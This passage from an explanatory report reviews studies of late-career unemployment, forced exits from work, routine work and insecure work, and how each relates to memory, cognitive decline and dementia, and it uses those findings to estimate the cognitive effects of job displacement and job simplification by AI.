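Two studies come closer to AI displacement than the pension studies do because they cover people who lost work in their fifties and early sixties, mostly not by choice. In the European study, people who became unemployed did almost as well on later memory tests as similar people who kept working. In the American study, men in places where jobs disappeared scored lower than men elsewhere, and the implied loss per man out of work is more than ten times the largest loss in the European study.

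### Unemployment in Europe

Freise, Schmitz and Westphal (2022), in *Late-Career Unemployment and Cognitive Abilities*, used interviews from 2004 to 2020 in Europe and Israel. They followed 3,183 people aged 50 to 65 who had a job at one interview and had become unemployed by the next, 623 of them because their workplace had closed. They compared each unemployed person with workers of the same age and sex in the same country and year, drawn from 19,435 people who were never unemployed during the study.

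The researchers used an event study, which lines up everyone's interviews around the date they became unemployed. They compared scores at each interview with scores at the last interview before unemployment. The interviews were about two years apart and continued for roughly eight years after people lost their jobs.

Suppose a woman recalls 10.4 words at 57, loses her job, and recalls 10.1 at 61. Over the same four years, the average score of the workers matched to her falls from 10.9 to 10.7. The estimate compares changes in score, so it isn't affected by her starting half a word lower. Her score falls by 0.3 words and theirs by 0.2, so the estimated effect of unemployment is a loss of 0.1 words.

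The full calculation splits each score into parts:

score = person's own level + year + age + practice + time since job loss + chance

Freise and colleagues set the "time since job loss" term to zero at the baseline interview and for everyone in the comparison group. The practice term is important because people who took the test a second time recalled almost half a word more, a larger difference than any effect of unemployment in the study.

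Freise and colleagues followed the same people over time and found no change in word recall after job loss that was clearly different from zero. The largest estimated loss was 0.2 words, or about 6% of an SD. It appeared about four years after the job loss and was gone two years later. A simple comparison makes unemployment look more harmful, because unemployed people recalled about one word fewer than others in the same ten-year age band.

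Most of the one-word gap therefore seems to exist because people with weaker memories are more likely to become unemployed. *Memory function and early exit from paid employment through different pathways* supports this explanation, reporting that European workers with low memory test scores were 1.6 times as likely to leave work through unemployment. Their scores also fell in the years after they became unemployed, but some decline is normal at that age.

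Freise and colleagues' data rule out an average loss of more than 0.23 words (7% of an SD) for the whole group, but only losses above 0.5 words (15% of an SD) for people whose workplace closed. The smaller group gives the more convincing test, because one worker's memory doesn't cause a workplace to close. A loss of 15% of an SD would move an average worker from the 50th percentile to the 44th. That is slightly more than the German women in Bergschneider and colleagues' study lost per year of retirement, so the results for closures still allow for a modest effect.

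### Checks on the European result

An event study gives the right answer only if the two groups' scores would have changed in parallel without the job losses. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether scores moved in parallel beforehand. Between the last two interviews before the job loss, the scores of people who later became unemployed fell by about 0.15 words relative to the comparison group. Freise and colleagues treat this fall as negligible, and it could easily be chance, but it is about as large as the effects they were looking for.

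If the dip was real, declining memory may have led some people to lose their jobs. Or workers who saw a layoff coming may have made less effort to learn, the "on-the-job" effect that Rohwedder and Willis describe. In that case, the baseline was already too low and the study missed part of the loss. Freise and colleagues found no clear sign of an earlier decline among people whose workplace closed, which makes both explanations less likely.

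The results could also be biased if the people who suffered most stopped taking part. Some may have died, since layoffs can raise mortality. About eight years after the job loss, the dropout rate was 3.6 percentage points higher among people who had been unemployed. Freise and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that all these extra dropouts had the worst memories, and the result barely changed.

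The loss was also small on other tests. After unemployment, people named 0.13 fewer animals in a minute, compared with an average of about 23, and their numeracy and awareness of the date hardly changed. Results were similar for men and women, and for people younger and older than 58.

Former blue-collar workers lost slightly more cognitive ability than white-collar workers, though the difference could have been due to chance. People from physically demanding jobs also lost slightly more, whereas Mazzonna and Peracchi found an immediate gain when people retired from such jobs. Perhaps relief from physical work helps only people who can afford to stop working.

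Freise and colleagues repeated their analysis with the American and English surveys. The American loss was even smaller than the European one. The English loss was larger, at 0.23 words, but still not statistically significant. The English result is also less trustworthy, because the two groups' scores had not moved in parallel before the job losses.

### What happened after the job loss

Most people in the European study were not unemployed for long. The median spell lasted 1.3 years, and 76% were unemployed at only one interview. About two years after that interview, 39% were working, 25% had retired, and 26% were still unemployed or unemployed again.

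Unemployment harmed their mental health for a time. The share of people who said they had recently felt sad or depressed rose by about seven percentage points, and the share taking medicine for depression or anxiety rose by 1.5 points, an increase of about a third. Both effects had disappeared by the next interview. Sleep problems also became more common, though that estimate was less certain. Because the same method and survey detected a change in mood, the memory result is harder to dismiss as a failure to detect anything. The results also suggest that temporary depression doesn't lower word recall much.

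The more lasting change was earlier retirement. For about six years after the interview at which they were first unemployed, people were about ten percentage points more likely to be retired than the comparison group. The gap then closed as the comparison group retired too.

People who had retired by the interview after their unemployment recalled 0.5 fewer words (15% of a standard deviation) about eight years after losing their jobs. Those who had returned to work or were still unemployed showed no clear loss. Freise and colleagues suggest that unemployment does no immediate damage but leads people to retire earlier, and that retirement then slowly lowers their scores. They are cautious about this explanation because people whose memory was already failing may have chosen to retire.

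Even if unemployment harms memory by pushing some people into early retirement, the effect would be too small to see in the average. Suppose early retirement lowers word recall by 0.6 words over six years, and unemployment makes one person in ten retire early. The average loss would be only 0.06 words (0.6 × 0.10), so an average close to zero can occur even when a minority has a real loss. This could matter for workers displaced by AI if they found it harder to get another job than the people in this study did.

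### Job losses in American labour markets

Kouchekinia and colleagues based their study on places rather than individual job losses, using data from the American Health and Retirement Study from 1996 to 2018. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline*, the data covered about 40,000 participants, and the study looked at Americans aged 51 to 75. It measured cognition on the survey's usual scale from 0 to 27.

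Kouchekinia and colleagues used the mix of industries in each commuting zone to predict how its employment would change. A commuting zone is a group of counties that form a single local labour market. Economists call this method a shift-share instrument. The "share" is the proportion of local jobs in each industry at the start, and the "shift" is how much that industry grows or shrinks nationally. Simply comparing places with high and low employment would be misleading, because poor health in an area can itself reduce employment.

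Take two invented areas with only two industries. In the first, 40% of jobs are in car manufacturing and 60% in health care. In the second, the shares are 10% and 90%. Over ten years, car manufacturing loses 20% of its jobs nationally and health care gains 5%. The predicted changes in employment are:

First area: 0.40 × (−20%) + 0.60 × 5% = −5%

Second area: 0.10 × (−20%) + 0.90 × 5% = +2.5%

The researchers then check whether older people in the first area are less likely to be working than those in the second, and whether they score lower on cognitive tests. They divide the difference in scores by the difference in employment, as in studies of pension rules. Reverse causation can't produce the result, because the prediction doesn't depend on what any local worker does.

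The method still assumes that car-making areas would have had the same cognitive decline as health-care areas if car manufacturing had not shrunk. This could be wrong if, for example, decades of factory work had damaged people's health. Kouchekinia and colleagues found some evidence to support the assumption. They divided areas into four groups by employment growth and found that people in their early fifties had similar scores in all four. By their seventies, people in the slowest-growing areas scored a full point lower than those in the fastest-growing areas.

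Scores were equal at 51, so people in declining areas did not start out worse, but they may already have been on course to decline faster. Much of the gap appeared at ages when most people retire wherever they live. This could mean that the harm from earlier job loss builds up slowly, or that something else about declining areas affects people in old age.

The main estimate concerns men aged 51 to 64. American men's employment rate falls by 18 percentage points between ages 51 and 61. Kouchekinia and colleagues calculate that if it fell by only nine points, men's average cognitive score would be 0.1 standard deviations higher, which is about as much as the average man's score declines over those ten years.

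### Women and older men

The American study provides little evidence about women or older men, because the estimated changes in local demand did not predict their employment well. Women more often work in industries whose presence varies little from place to place, such as education and health care. Many older men leave work because they have reached retirement age, whatever is happening to local employers.

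This makes the instrument weak for both groups, so a small difference between areas that has nothing to do with work could badly distort the estimate.

The lack of a clear result for women is therefore not evidence that losing a job harms them less. But it leaves a large gap in the evidence, since AI can do many of the clerical tasks that women often perform. The European study provides better evidence on women, and its estimates for men and women were similar.

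### How far apart are the results?

The American figure of 0.1 SD is an average over all men, including the large majority whose employment would not have changed. To compare it with the European result, it has to be divided among the men whose employment did change:

0.1 / 0.09 = 1.1 SD per man

The American loss of 1.1 SD would be about 3.6 words on the word recall test. That is about 18 times the largest loss in the European study, which was 0.2 words, and about seven times the largest loss consistent with the European results for workplace closures.

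A loss of 1.1 SD is hard to believe as the effect of losing one job. It is about eleven times the average man's decline between ages 51 and 61, and nearly three times the top of the range that Lövdén and colleagues associate with five extra years of education. It is close to Rohwedder and Willis's estimate of 1.4 SD for retirement, which later studies with better comparisons did not reproduce.

Country can't explain the difference between the American and European results, because Freise and colleagues found an even smaller effect in the same American survey over almost the same years. The choice of test probably doesn't explain it either, since word recall accounts for 20 of the 27 points on the scale that Kouchekinia and colleagues used. The American result covers only men, but that isn't enough to explain the difference, because unemployed men in Europe lost very little.

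### Long and short periods without work

The American men may have been out of work for much longer. When a local industry shrinks for good, a 55-year-old who loses his job may never find another. Someone who isn't working at 61 could have stopped ten years earlier, so the 1.1 SD may be the total loss over many years.

At the yearly rates found in the pension studies, a loss of 1.1 SD would take about 18 years using Mazzonna and Peracchi's estimate of 6% of an SD a year, or more than eight years using the 13% found among German women. Men aged 51 to 64 could have been out of work for at most 13 years since turning 51, and most would have been out for much less. Long joblessness could therefore explain the American figure only if it was unusually harmful or if nearly all these men had stopped working very early.

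The European data also suggest that long joblessness is not harmful enough to cause a loss of 3.6 words. People who were unemployed at more than one interview lost about 0.2 words, and people who soon retired lost 0.5 words over eight years. But only about 7% of the unemployed group were out of work for three or more interviews in a row, so the study can't show much about people who never work again.

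### Harm to people whose employment did not change

The American calculation relies on the assumption that a slump affects cognition only by changing who works. If a slump also lowers the scores of people who keep their jobs, their loss is wrongly counted as part of the loss among the men who stopped working.

Slight harm to the men who did not stop working would reconcile the two studies. In a group of 100 men, an average loss of 0.1 SD adds up to 10 SD. If the nine who stopped working each lost 0.15 SD, the most that the European results for closures allow, they would account for 1.35 SD of that total. The other 91 would then have lost an average of just under 0.1 SD.

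Evidence is mixed on whether slumps harm people in this way. In *Economic Downturns, Retirement and Long-Term Cognitive Function among Older Americans*, Hessel, Riumallo-Herl and colleagues (2017) used state unemployment rates to count how many years of unusually high unemployment each of 13,577 people had lived through between the ages of 55 and 64. After 65, people with five or more such years scored 0.22 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 15, than those with at most one. Two such years were associated with a loss of 0.09 points.

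The loss appeared only among people who were already out of the labour force at 54. About 71% of them were women, and only around 6% found work over the next ten years. The slump must therefore have affected most of them in some way other than through their own employment, perhaps through a husband's lost wages or cuts to local services. This is good evidence that the key assumption of the American study could fail.

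Hessel and colleagues found no cognitive loss associated with economic slumps among people who had a job at 54. This counts against the idea that slumps harm people who stay in work. It also does not directly support the claim that losing a job is harmful, though they point out that a cognitive loss among the few who became unemployed could be hidden by the many who did not.

Fear of losing a job could also harm people who keep working. Beidelman and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this, but their own results for women don't support it. Women who had spent most of the period from 1998 to 2014 in insecure jobs scored no lower than women in secure ones. Women who had retired early scored 0.30 SD lower on memory, and those outside the labour force 0.32 SD lower. These are large differences, but women with poorer health or memory may be more likely to stop working early.

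### Different people and imprecise estimates

The two studies also measure the effect on different people. The European result is an average over everyone who became unemployed, including office workers who soon found another job. The American result applies only to men who work when local demand is strong but not when it is weak. These men probably include many factory workers with few other employers nearby. Some of them may lose much more cognitive ability than the average unemployed European, but a loss 18 times as large is doubtful because European blue-collar workers lost little.

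The studies also differ in who counts as having lost work. The European study, by Freise and colleagues, included people only if they became unemployed, so it left out workers who went straight from a closing factory to a disability benefit or early retirement. The American study counted anyone who wasn't working. The people left out of the European study are the least likely to return to work, so its average may exclude some of those who lose the most.

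The American estimate is also less precise than one might expect from a survey of 40,000 people. Men in the same area experience the same slump, and areas with similar industries experience the same national trends, so the estimate is based on far fewer separate slumps than men. If the margin of error were 0.9 SD either way, an estimate of 1.1 SD would still be statistically significant, but the true loss could be as small as 0.2 SD, close to what the European results for closures allow. Estimates this imprecise also tend to be too large when they reach significance, because smaller ones would not have reached it.

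No single explanation closes the gap, but several together could. Suppose the men who stop working stay out for five years and lose 6% of an SD a year, or 0.3 SD in total, while a slump costs everyone else 0.05 SD. In a group of 100 men, nine of whom stop working, the average loss is:

(9 × 0.3 + 91 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.07 SD

Chance could easily turn 0.07 into 0.1. In this example, the true loss per man out of work is 0.3 SD, not 1.1.

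The European study is therefore the better guide to what happens when one person loses a job and the local economy is otherwise healthy. The average cognitive loss over the following eight years is probably between zero and 15% of a standard deviation, and people who return to work soon probably lose very little. People who never work again may lose more, but neither study measures their loss well.

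The American study may be more useful for judging what happens when many people in one place lose their jobs at once. Its result for a whole area includes any harm that a slump does to people who keep their jobs, and how the loss divides among individuals doesn't matter for this purpose. Neumark, one of its researchers, told Rogelberg that the findings were a reason to consider the consequences of a "really large-scale decline in employment". If AI lowered employment among men in their fifties by nine percentage points in some areas, the estimate implies an average loss of 0.1 SD there. This assumes that AI would affect an area as a shrinking industry does, and Kouchekinia and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate first needs replication.

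### The Irish marriage bar

From the 1930s until the 1970s, Ireland's "marriage bar" forced many women to give up work when they married, which allows researchers to study women who lost their jobs decades before retirement age. The law applied to primary school teachers until 1958 and to civil servants until 1973. Banks, utilities and large manufacturers also often dismissed women who married, until the government outlawed the practice in 1977.

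In *Effect of Retirement on Cognition*, Mosca and Wright (2018) studied 2,519 Irish women with an average age of 66, of whom 318 had left a job because of the marriage bar. Nurses tested the women's mental speed and ability to switch between tasks. In one test, the women drew a line through numbered circles in order, alternating between pink and yellow. In another, they pressed a button as quickly as possible to match a word on a screen.

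Each extra year since a woman's last job was associated with a result 0.1% to 0.3% worse, depending on the test, and each extra year of age with a result 0.8% to 2.1% worse. On these figures, a woman who had been out of work for 30 years performed like a working woman three or four years older. Before the researchers allowed for age, schooling and childhood circumstances, the association with time out of work was four to five times as large.

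These figures come from comparing women who had been out of work for different lengths of time, for any reason. Women who had lost a job because of the marriage bar did not do significantly better or worse on any of the four measures. When Mosca and Wright used the bar as an instrument, the effect of time out of work was also indistinguishable from zero. Because women who chose jobs with a marriage bar may have been unusual, they also tried instruments based on a woman's year of birth, and still concluded that the effect was small.

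The marriage bar is a weaker test than it seems because some of the women later returned to work, so on average it added only about five years to the time since a woman's last job. If each of those years lowers cognitive performance by 0.2%, the expected difference is about 1%, which would be hard to detect in a group of 318. The study can't rule out harm from being forced out of work, but it would probably have detected a very large lasting loss.

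Mosca and Wright suggest several reasons why the effect was so small. Women may have misremembered when they stopped working, which would make the comparison less accurate. They may also have found other activities as stimulating as work, though the survey offered little support for this. Genes seem to strongly influence how fast mental speed declines, so tests of speed may be a poor way to detect the effects of work, and tests of memory might have shown a larger loss.

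A woman who left a bank at 25 to raise children was in a very different position from a bank clerk whom AI displaces at 52. She had expected to leave, nearly all her married friends had done the same, and most households relied on a husband's wage. She also had decades to build a life around something else. The displaced clerk has less time to do that and more reason to worry about money.

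## Long-term studies of work histories and the mental demands of jobs

Studies of pensions and layoffs mostly follow people for ten years or less, so they can't show whether a man who spent much of his working life unemployed has a worse memory at 65, or whether 30 years of sorting parcels leaves someone worse off at 75 than 30 years of teaching. A few studies cover enough of people's lives to make these comparisons. But in these studies, no pension rule or factory closure decided who was out of work or who got the dull job, so the results depend on how well researchers adjust for differences between people that existed from the start.

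### Years out of work

British researchers have followed a group of people since their birth in one week of 1946. Sizer, Sacker and colleagues (2024), in *Non-employment over the working life*, added up the time each person had spent out of paid work, for any reason, between leaving education and their early sixties. The participants then took two tests, one in which they tried to learn a list of 15 words and another in which they had a minute to search a grid for two letters. They had also taken ability tests at age eight.

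Men who had been out of work for more than 15 years scored 0.72 SD lower on the memory test than men who had been out for a year or less. A gap of that size separates the 50th percentile from the 24th. The paper's abstract describes the figure as fully adjusted, but its results table shows that it is the raw gap. Adjustment changes it a great deal:

| Differences allowed for | Gap in verbal memory | Gap in processing speed |
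|---|---|---|
| None | −0.72 SD | −0.61 SD |
| Childhood ability, family background, teenage mental health and schooling | −0.50 SD | −0.56 SD |
| The same, plus social class and complexity of the job | −0.15 SD | −0.58 SD |
| All of these, plus health and lifestyle | −0.12 SD | −0.51 SD |

Nearly a third of the memory gap reflects differences that existed by early adulthood. Most of the rest disappears when men are compared with others of similar social class who did similar work. Perhaps men in simple jobs were more often out of work and would have had weaker memories anyway. But long absences may also have pushed men into simpler jobs, in which case this adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate. The measure of social class also had a category for people who weren't working, so it overlaps with the absences being studied. The true effect on memory could lie anywhere between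 the gap that remains after adjusting for early differences and the smaller gap that remains after also adjusting for class and type of work.

The gap in processing speed barely changed, which makes it harder to dismiss. However, only 3.6% of the men, about 30 of those tested, had been out of work for more than 15 years, and the plausible size of the gap ranges from almost nothing to a full standard deviation. Sizer and colleagues also didn't know why these men were out of work, and a long illness could both keep a man at home and slow his thinking.

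The results for shorter absences matter more for most displaced workers. Men who had been out of work for one to 15 years scored about as well in their early sixties as men who had hardly been out of work.

Sizer and colleagues tested people again at 69 and concluded that long absences from work speed up men's cognitive decline, but the pattern is inconsistent. Memory declined faster in men who had been out of work for 10 to 15 years, and search speed declined faster in those who had been out for five to 10. Neither declined faster in the men who had been out longest, who should have fared worst if time out of work causes the decline. The researchers made 32 comparisons, covering two tests, both sexes, four lengths of absence, and both the level of performance and its decline. Three were statistically significant after full adjustment, when chance alone would produce one or two.

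About a fifth of the women had been out of work for more than 15 years, but they scored no worse than other women and declined no faster. Sizer and colleagues suggest that raising children gave them other kinds of mental exercise. It was also normal for women of that generation to leave work, whereas a man who was out of work that long was often ill or had other problems. Like the evidence from the Irish marriage bar, this finding counts against the idea that lacking a paid job is harmful whatever the reason.

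### Interrupted and insecure careers

A career that ended once and one that was interrupted repeatedly can involve the same total time out of work. The American study by Beidelman and colleagues also looked at the order of events. At each interview from 1998 to 2014, they put each of 2,418 people into one of seven states, such as securely employed, insecurely employed, unemployed or retired. They then measured how many changes it would take to turn one person's history into another's. "Employed, employed, retired" becomes "employed, unemployed, retired" with one substitution, so those two histories are similar. Grouping similar histories produced six types of career for each sex.

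The 181 men who moved between work, unemployment and retirement were the most like repeatedly displaced workers. In 2016 their overall cognitive score was 0.29 SD lower than that of men who had stayed in secure jobs, which Beidelman and colleagues equate to about seven years of aging. Their odds of having mild cognitive impairment or dementia were twice as high, though the margin of error ranges from barely higher to almost four times as high. Their memory scores were not clearly worse.

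Beidelman and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain results like these only if it roughly doubled both the chance of such a career and the risk of poor cognition, which a long-standing illness might do. Women who had retired early or stayed outside the labour force also had nearly twice the odds of impairment, but this link weakened when the researchers left out people who were disabled at the start.

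Women who spent years in insecure jobs had less than half the odds of impairment of women in secure ones (an odds ratio of 0.46). If 25 in every 100 securely employed women were impaired, about 13 in every 100 insecurely employed women would be. Beidelman and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that workers who fear for their jobs may put in more effort.

The way the groups were formed could also explain the result. A woman who feared a layoff in 1998 and lost her job in 2000 would probably have been placed in a different group. The insecure group therefore consists largely of women who worried for years but kept working, which is easier for someone healthy and mentally sharp. The group also had only 148 members, and it was no longer distinct when the researchers changed how they measured similarity between careers. They rightly treat the result with caution.

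Self-employed women scored 0.24 SD lower on memory than securely employed women, even though they worked through most of the period. That gap is close to the 0.30 SD gap for women who retired early. This counts against the view that steady work protects the mind, and it means that something other than being out of work must explain at least part of the differences between these groups.

Yu, Langa and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Perceived Job Insecurity With Subsequent Memory Function and Decline*, asked 9,538 workers aged 55 and over in England and the United States whether their job security was poor, and about a quarter agreed. Allowing for age, sex and similar characteristics, these workers scored 0.11 SD lower on word recall than the others. The gap shrank to 0.06 SD after adjustment for schooling, occupation and wealth, and to 0.04 SD, or about an eighth of a word, after adjustment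 for health, habits and depression.

During up to ten years of follow-up, the insecure workers' memory declined no faster than other workers'. The gap in memory between the two groups looked larger in the United States, where laid-off workers have a weaker safety net, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Years under the threat of replacement by AI may be miserable, but on this evidence they probably have little effect on the memory of people who keep their jobs.

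### How researchers measure routine work

Automation can also change a job without eliminating it. To study the effect of simpler work, researchers need to score thousands of careers on how much thinking they involved. One common score is routine task intensity, which measures how much of an occupation consists of repetitive tasks rather than analysis or judgement.

Mekonnen, Skirbekk and colleagues (2025), in *Mediators of educational differences in dementia risk later in life*, describe its ingredients. They come from O*NET, an American government database that rates the tasks in each occupation. Two of the ratings are for routine work, either manual (repeating the same movements) or cognitive (following a set procedure, as in data entry). The other two are for non-routine work, either analytical (solving new problems) or interpersonal (such as persuading or managing people). The index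 rises with the first pair and falls with the second. A simple version subtracts one average from the other:

routine task intensity = average of the two routine scores − average of the two non-routine scores

Suppose the average occupation scores zero on every task measure. A sorting clerk scores 1.4 and 1.0 for routine tasks and −1.0 and −0.8 for non-routine ones, so the index is 1.2 − (−0.9) = 2.1. A teacher scores −0.8 and −0.4 for routine tasks and 1.0 and 1.4 for non-routine ones, so the index is −0.6 − 1.2 = −1.8.

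The index is easy to apply because it needs only a job title, and people whose memory is failing can't distort it by misdescribing their work. But it gives everyone with the same title the same score, so a clerk who redesigned the sorting system scores the same as every other clerk. Mekonnen and colleagues also applied American ratings from 2003 to Norwegian careers that had begun decades earlier.

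### Routine work and later diagnoses in Norway

*Trajectories of Occupational Cognitive Demands and Risk of Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Edwin and colleagues, 2024), the largest study to link this index to diagnoses, covers people aged about 70 and over in one Norwegian county. It used national registers to trace the occupations of 7,003 people from age 30 to 65, and sorted them into four groups by how routine their work had been. *Do occupational demands affect cognitive trajectories?* (Molano, 2024) gives examples of the jobs in each group. The least routine group, a fifth of the total, included teachers. Childcare workers were typical of the next group (23%), and shop staff and nursing assistants of the third (37%). The most routine group, another fifth, included sorting clerks.

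The participants had clinical assessments between 2017 and 2019. According to Molano, all three of the more routine groups had higher risks of mild cognitive impairment and dementia than the least routine group when the researchers adjusted only for age and sex. Adjusting for schooling as well lowered the risks, and the relative risk ratios for the most routine group were 1.74 for mild cognitive impairment and 1.37 for dementia. Further adjustment for income, health and habits lowered these ratios only slightly, to 1.66 and 1.31, but the dementia result was no longer statistically significant.

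A relative risk ratio of 1.37 doesn't mean that 37% more people had dementia. It compares the number of people with a diagnosis to the number with no impairment. Suppose that of every 100 people from the least routine jobs, 62 are unimpaired, 28 have mild cognitive impairment and 10 have dementia. For the most routine jobs, the two ratios become:

Mild cognitive impairment: (28 / 62) × 1.74 = 0.79 for each unimpaired person

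Dementia: (10 / 62) × 1.37 = 0.22 for each unimpaired person

Out of 100 people, that leaves about 50 unimpaired, 39 with mild cognitive impairment and 11 with dementia. In this example, routine work is associated with 11 more cases of mild impairment but only one more case of dementia.

The difference was concentrated in mild impairment, which is a reason for caution. Participants had one assessment in old age, so the study can't show whether people from routine jobs declined faster or had always been closer to the threshold for a diagnosis.

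Mekonnen and colleagues' results, from the same Norwegian population, also weaken the case that routine work causes dementia. People with less schooling did more routine work and more often developed dementia. If routine work caused much dementia, it should explain part of this gap. The researchers found clear contributions to the gap from anxiety and depression, high blood pressure, inactivity, smoking and heart disease in midlife, but not from routine work. However, their analysis counted people with mild cognitive impairment as not having dementia, so it doesn't contradict the stronger of Edwin and colleagues' two findings.

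Mekonnen and colleagues inferred each person's occupation from their industry and type of education, so a routine score based on these occupations is partly a measure of schooling. If Edwin and colleagues used the same occupation codes, their adjusted figures would separate the effect of the job from that of education less well than they appear to.

Earlier automation was best at eliminating routine jobs, so some people in the most routine group may have lost work because of it. Some of the harm that the study attributed to routine work could therefore have come from job loss.

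### Stimulating work and dementia elsewhere

A much larger study, *Cognitive stimulation in the workplace, plasma proteins, and risk of dementia* (Kivimäki, Walker and colleagues, 2021), used workers' own descriptions of their jobs. It combined seven studies from Britain, France, Sweden and Finland, with 107,896 participants whose average age at the start was 45. The researchers called a job stimulating if it was demanding and gave the worker a lot of control over how to do it. They called jobs with low demands and low control, often known as passive jobs, unstimulating.

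Over an average of nearly 17 years, 1,143 people developed dementia. The rate was 4.8 cases a year per 10,000 people in stimulating jobs and 7.3 in passive ones. After adjustment for age and sex, people in stimulating jobs had a 23% lower risk than those in passive jobs. Further adjustment for education, health and habits reduced the difference to 18%. By age 80, 8.8% of people from stimulating jobs had developed dementia. People from passive jobs reached that share at 78.3, less than two years earlier.

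People whose jobs were demanding or gave them control, but not both, had no lower risk than people in passive jobs. This fits poorly with a simple dose-response account, but grouping two very different kinds of job together may have hidden a benefit. In *Physical and mental demands of work associated with dementia risk*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined demands and control separately. They followed 4,083 people aged 55 and over in Taiwan for an average of nearly ten years, and 513 developed dementia. People whose main occupation usually gave workers a lot of control had a 30% lower risk, and people from highly skilled occupations had a 39% lower risk than those from low-skilled ones. Psychological demands, such as working fast or being short of staff, made no clear difference. These results suggest that using skills and making decisions helps, but being busy does not.

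The Taiwanese study also linked physically demanding work to a 37% lower risk. That finding is fragile because the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, including the mental demands of the work. It also conflicts with *Trajectories of occupational physical activity and risk of later-life mild cognitive impairment*, in which Norwegians with consistently physical jobs had a higher risk of dementia than those with consistently sedentary jobs (a relative risk ratio of 1.34). Both studies scored people by occupation, so a single score for "physical" work covers both a gardener's steady walking and a porter's heavy lifting, which may affect health quite differently.

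Some studies find no benefit from demanding work. Sundström, Eriksson Sörman and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Demands at Work and Risk of Dementia*, followed 1,277 Swedes aged 60 and over for an average of 13.6 years. Of these, 376 developed dementia, and mental demands at work were not significantly related to the risk. The participants' age may partly explain this. *The role of Apolipoprotein E epsilon4*, a study of working conditions and a gene variant that raises the risk of dementia, reports that among participants aged 72 or younger, those who had spent more than ten years in passive jobs had about two and a half times the risk of those who had never had one. It found no link in older participants. If stimulating work delays dementia by a year or two but doesn't prevent it, a difference in risk could well fade with age.

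### Why able people's choice of job matters

These studies deal fairly well with reverse causation, because a job held 20 years before a diagnosis is unlikely to reflect early dementia. *Cognitive and social activities and long-term dementia risk*, which used data from the UK's Million Women Study, found that women who took no part in adult education, voluntary work or groups for art, craft or music were more likely to develop dementia over the next few years. There was almost no difference in the second decade of follow-up, so the inactivity was probably an early effect of the disease. In Kivimäki and colleagues' study, by contrast, people from stimulating jobs still had a 21% lower risk of dementia after ten years.

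Long follow-up does not, however, account for differences in ability that existed before people started work. Children who do well in tests tend to stay longer at school, get more demanding jobs and score higher in old age. In an invented example, future teachers score 0.8 SD higher at age 11 than future clerks. If 60% of that difference persists to age 70, the teachers would still score 0.48 SD higher (0.8 × 0.6), even if neither job had any effect on the mind. If researchers then found a gap of 0.6 SD at age 70, only 0.12 SD of it could be due to the work.

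Adjusting for schooling removes only part of this problem. Two people can leave school at 16 with the same qualifications, and the quicker of them is more likely to get a mentally demanding job. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that childhood IQ could explain their result. They also found that people in stimulating jobs had lower blood levels of some proteins that may hinder connections between nerve cells. This is a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that the jobs lowered the protein levels, because nobody measured whether the levels changed when people changed jobs.

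The British study of time out of work did have childhood scores, and adjusting for them helped shrink its memory gap considerably. But Sizer and colleagues cite research by Kohn and Schooler in which the complexity of people's work predicted their cognitive functioning 20 years later, even among people with similar ability at the start. Full adjustment for schooling can also remove some of the effect of the job, if schooling helps the mind partly by leading to better jobs.

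So demanding work probably has a real effect on cognition in old age, but one smaller than the published gaps. A stronger test would compare people who already had the same job when some employers automated part of it and others did not. Whose work changed would then have had little to do with the workers' ability.

### If AI makes a job more routine

An insurance adjuster visits damaged houses, decides what the insurer should pay and fills in the forms. If the job scores 0.2 for both routine and non-routine tasks, its index is zero. If AI then takes over the decisions and the adjuster only checks that each file is complete, the non-routine score might fall to −0.8. That would raise the index to 1.0, about half the sorting clerk's score.

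The Norwegian results allow a rough guess at what this could do in the worst case, in which AI turns work like a teacher's into work like a sorting clerk's. In the earlier example, a whole career in the most routine jobs went with 11 more cases of mild cognitive impairment per 100 people. A worker whose job changes at 50 would do routine work for only 15 of the 35 years between 30 and 65. If harm builds up evenly over time and selection accounts for half of the gap, the effect is:

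11 × (15 / 35) × 0.5 = 2.4 extra cases per 100 people

The same calculation for dementia gives about 0.2 extra cases per 100. Both assumptions are guesses, and most jobs would change less than assumed. Still, the figures suggest that simpler work late in a career poses a modest risk to any one person. A 25-year-old who enters a job that AI has already simplified would do simpler work for 35 years and so face a larger risk.

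Much would depend on which decisions the worker still makes. An adjuster who can overrule the software keeps some of the control that was associated with a lower risk of dementia in Taiwan. An adjuster who has to approve 80 files a day at a pace the software sets has high demands and little control, and in Yang and colleagues' study, people from such occupations had a 61% higher risk of dementia than people from occupations with low demands and a lot of control.

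The type of thinking that AI takes over may matter too. Zülke, Luppa and colleagues (2021), in *Association of mental demands in the workplace with cognitive function*, tested 941 Germans aged 60 to 77 who had a raised risk of dementia. Participants scored about half a point higher on a 30-point cognitive test for each step up a scale of how much their main job had relied on language. Those whose jobs had involved more planning or more new tasks had no clear advantage. If using language at work is what helps cognition, AI that writes reports and answers customers would remove more of the benefit than AI that draws up schedules. But Zülke and colleagues tested people only once, and those who were good with words may have chosen jobs that used them.

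### If AI removes the routine part

Now suppose AI fills in the adjuster's forms, but the adjuster still makes the visits and decisions. The routine score falls from 0.2 to −0.8 and the index from zero to −1.0, so the index improves by as much as it worsened in the earlier change. But the adjuster is thinking exactly as much as before and typing less. According to the use-it-or-lose-it hypothesis, this should not affect cognition unless something more demanding fills the time.

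It's therefore risky to read the Norwegian study as evidence that automating routine tasks will protect people's minds. Its index combines how much judgement a job requires with how repetitive it is, and teachers and sorting clerks differ in both. Any benefit would depend on how employers use the hours saved. An insurance adjuster gets more mental exercise if those hours go to disputed claims, but not if they go to processing twice as many simple ones.

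The employer may also decide it needs half as many adjusters. Those who stay could have more interesting work, while their former colleagues look for new jobs. A survey that scored only the remaining adjusters would record an improvement.

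## Illness and death after layoffs and automation

Death records from several countries show that displaced workers die at a higher rate than similar people who kept their jobs. These records include some of the people who fare worst after a layoff, whom memory surveys miss because people who are very ill or have died do not answer questions. The research did not include memory tests, so it provides only indirect evidence about cognition, through illnesses that also raise the risk of dementia.

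### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

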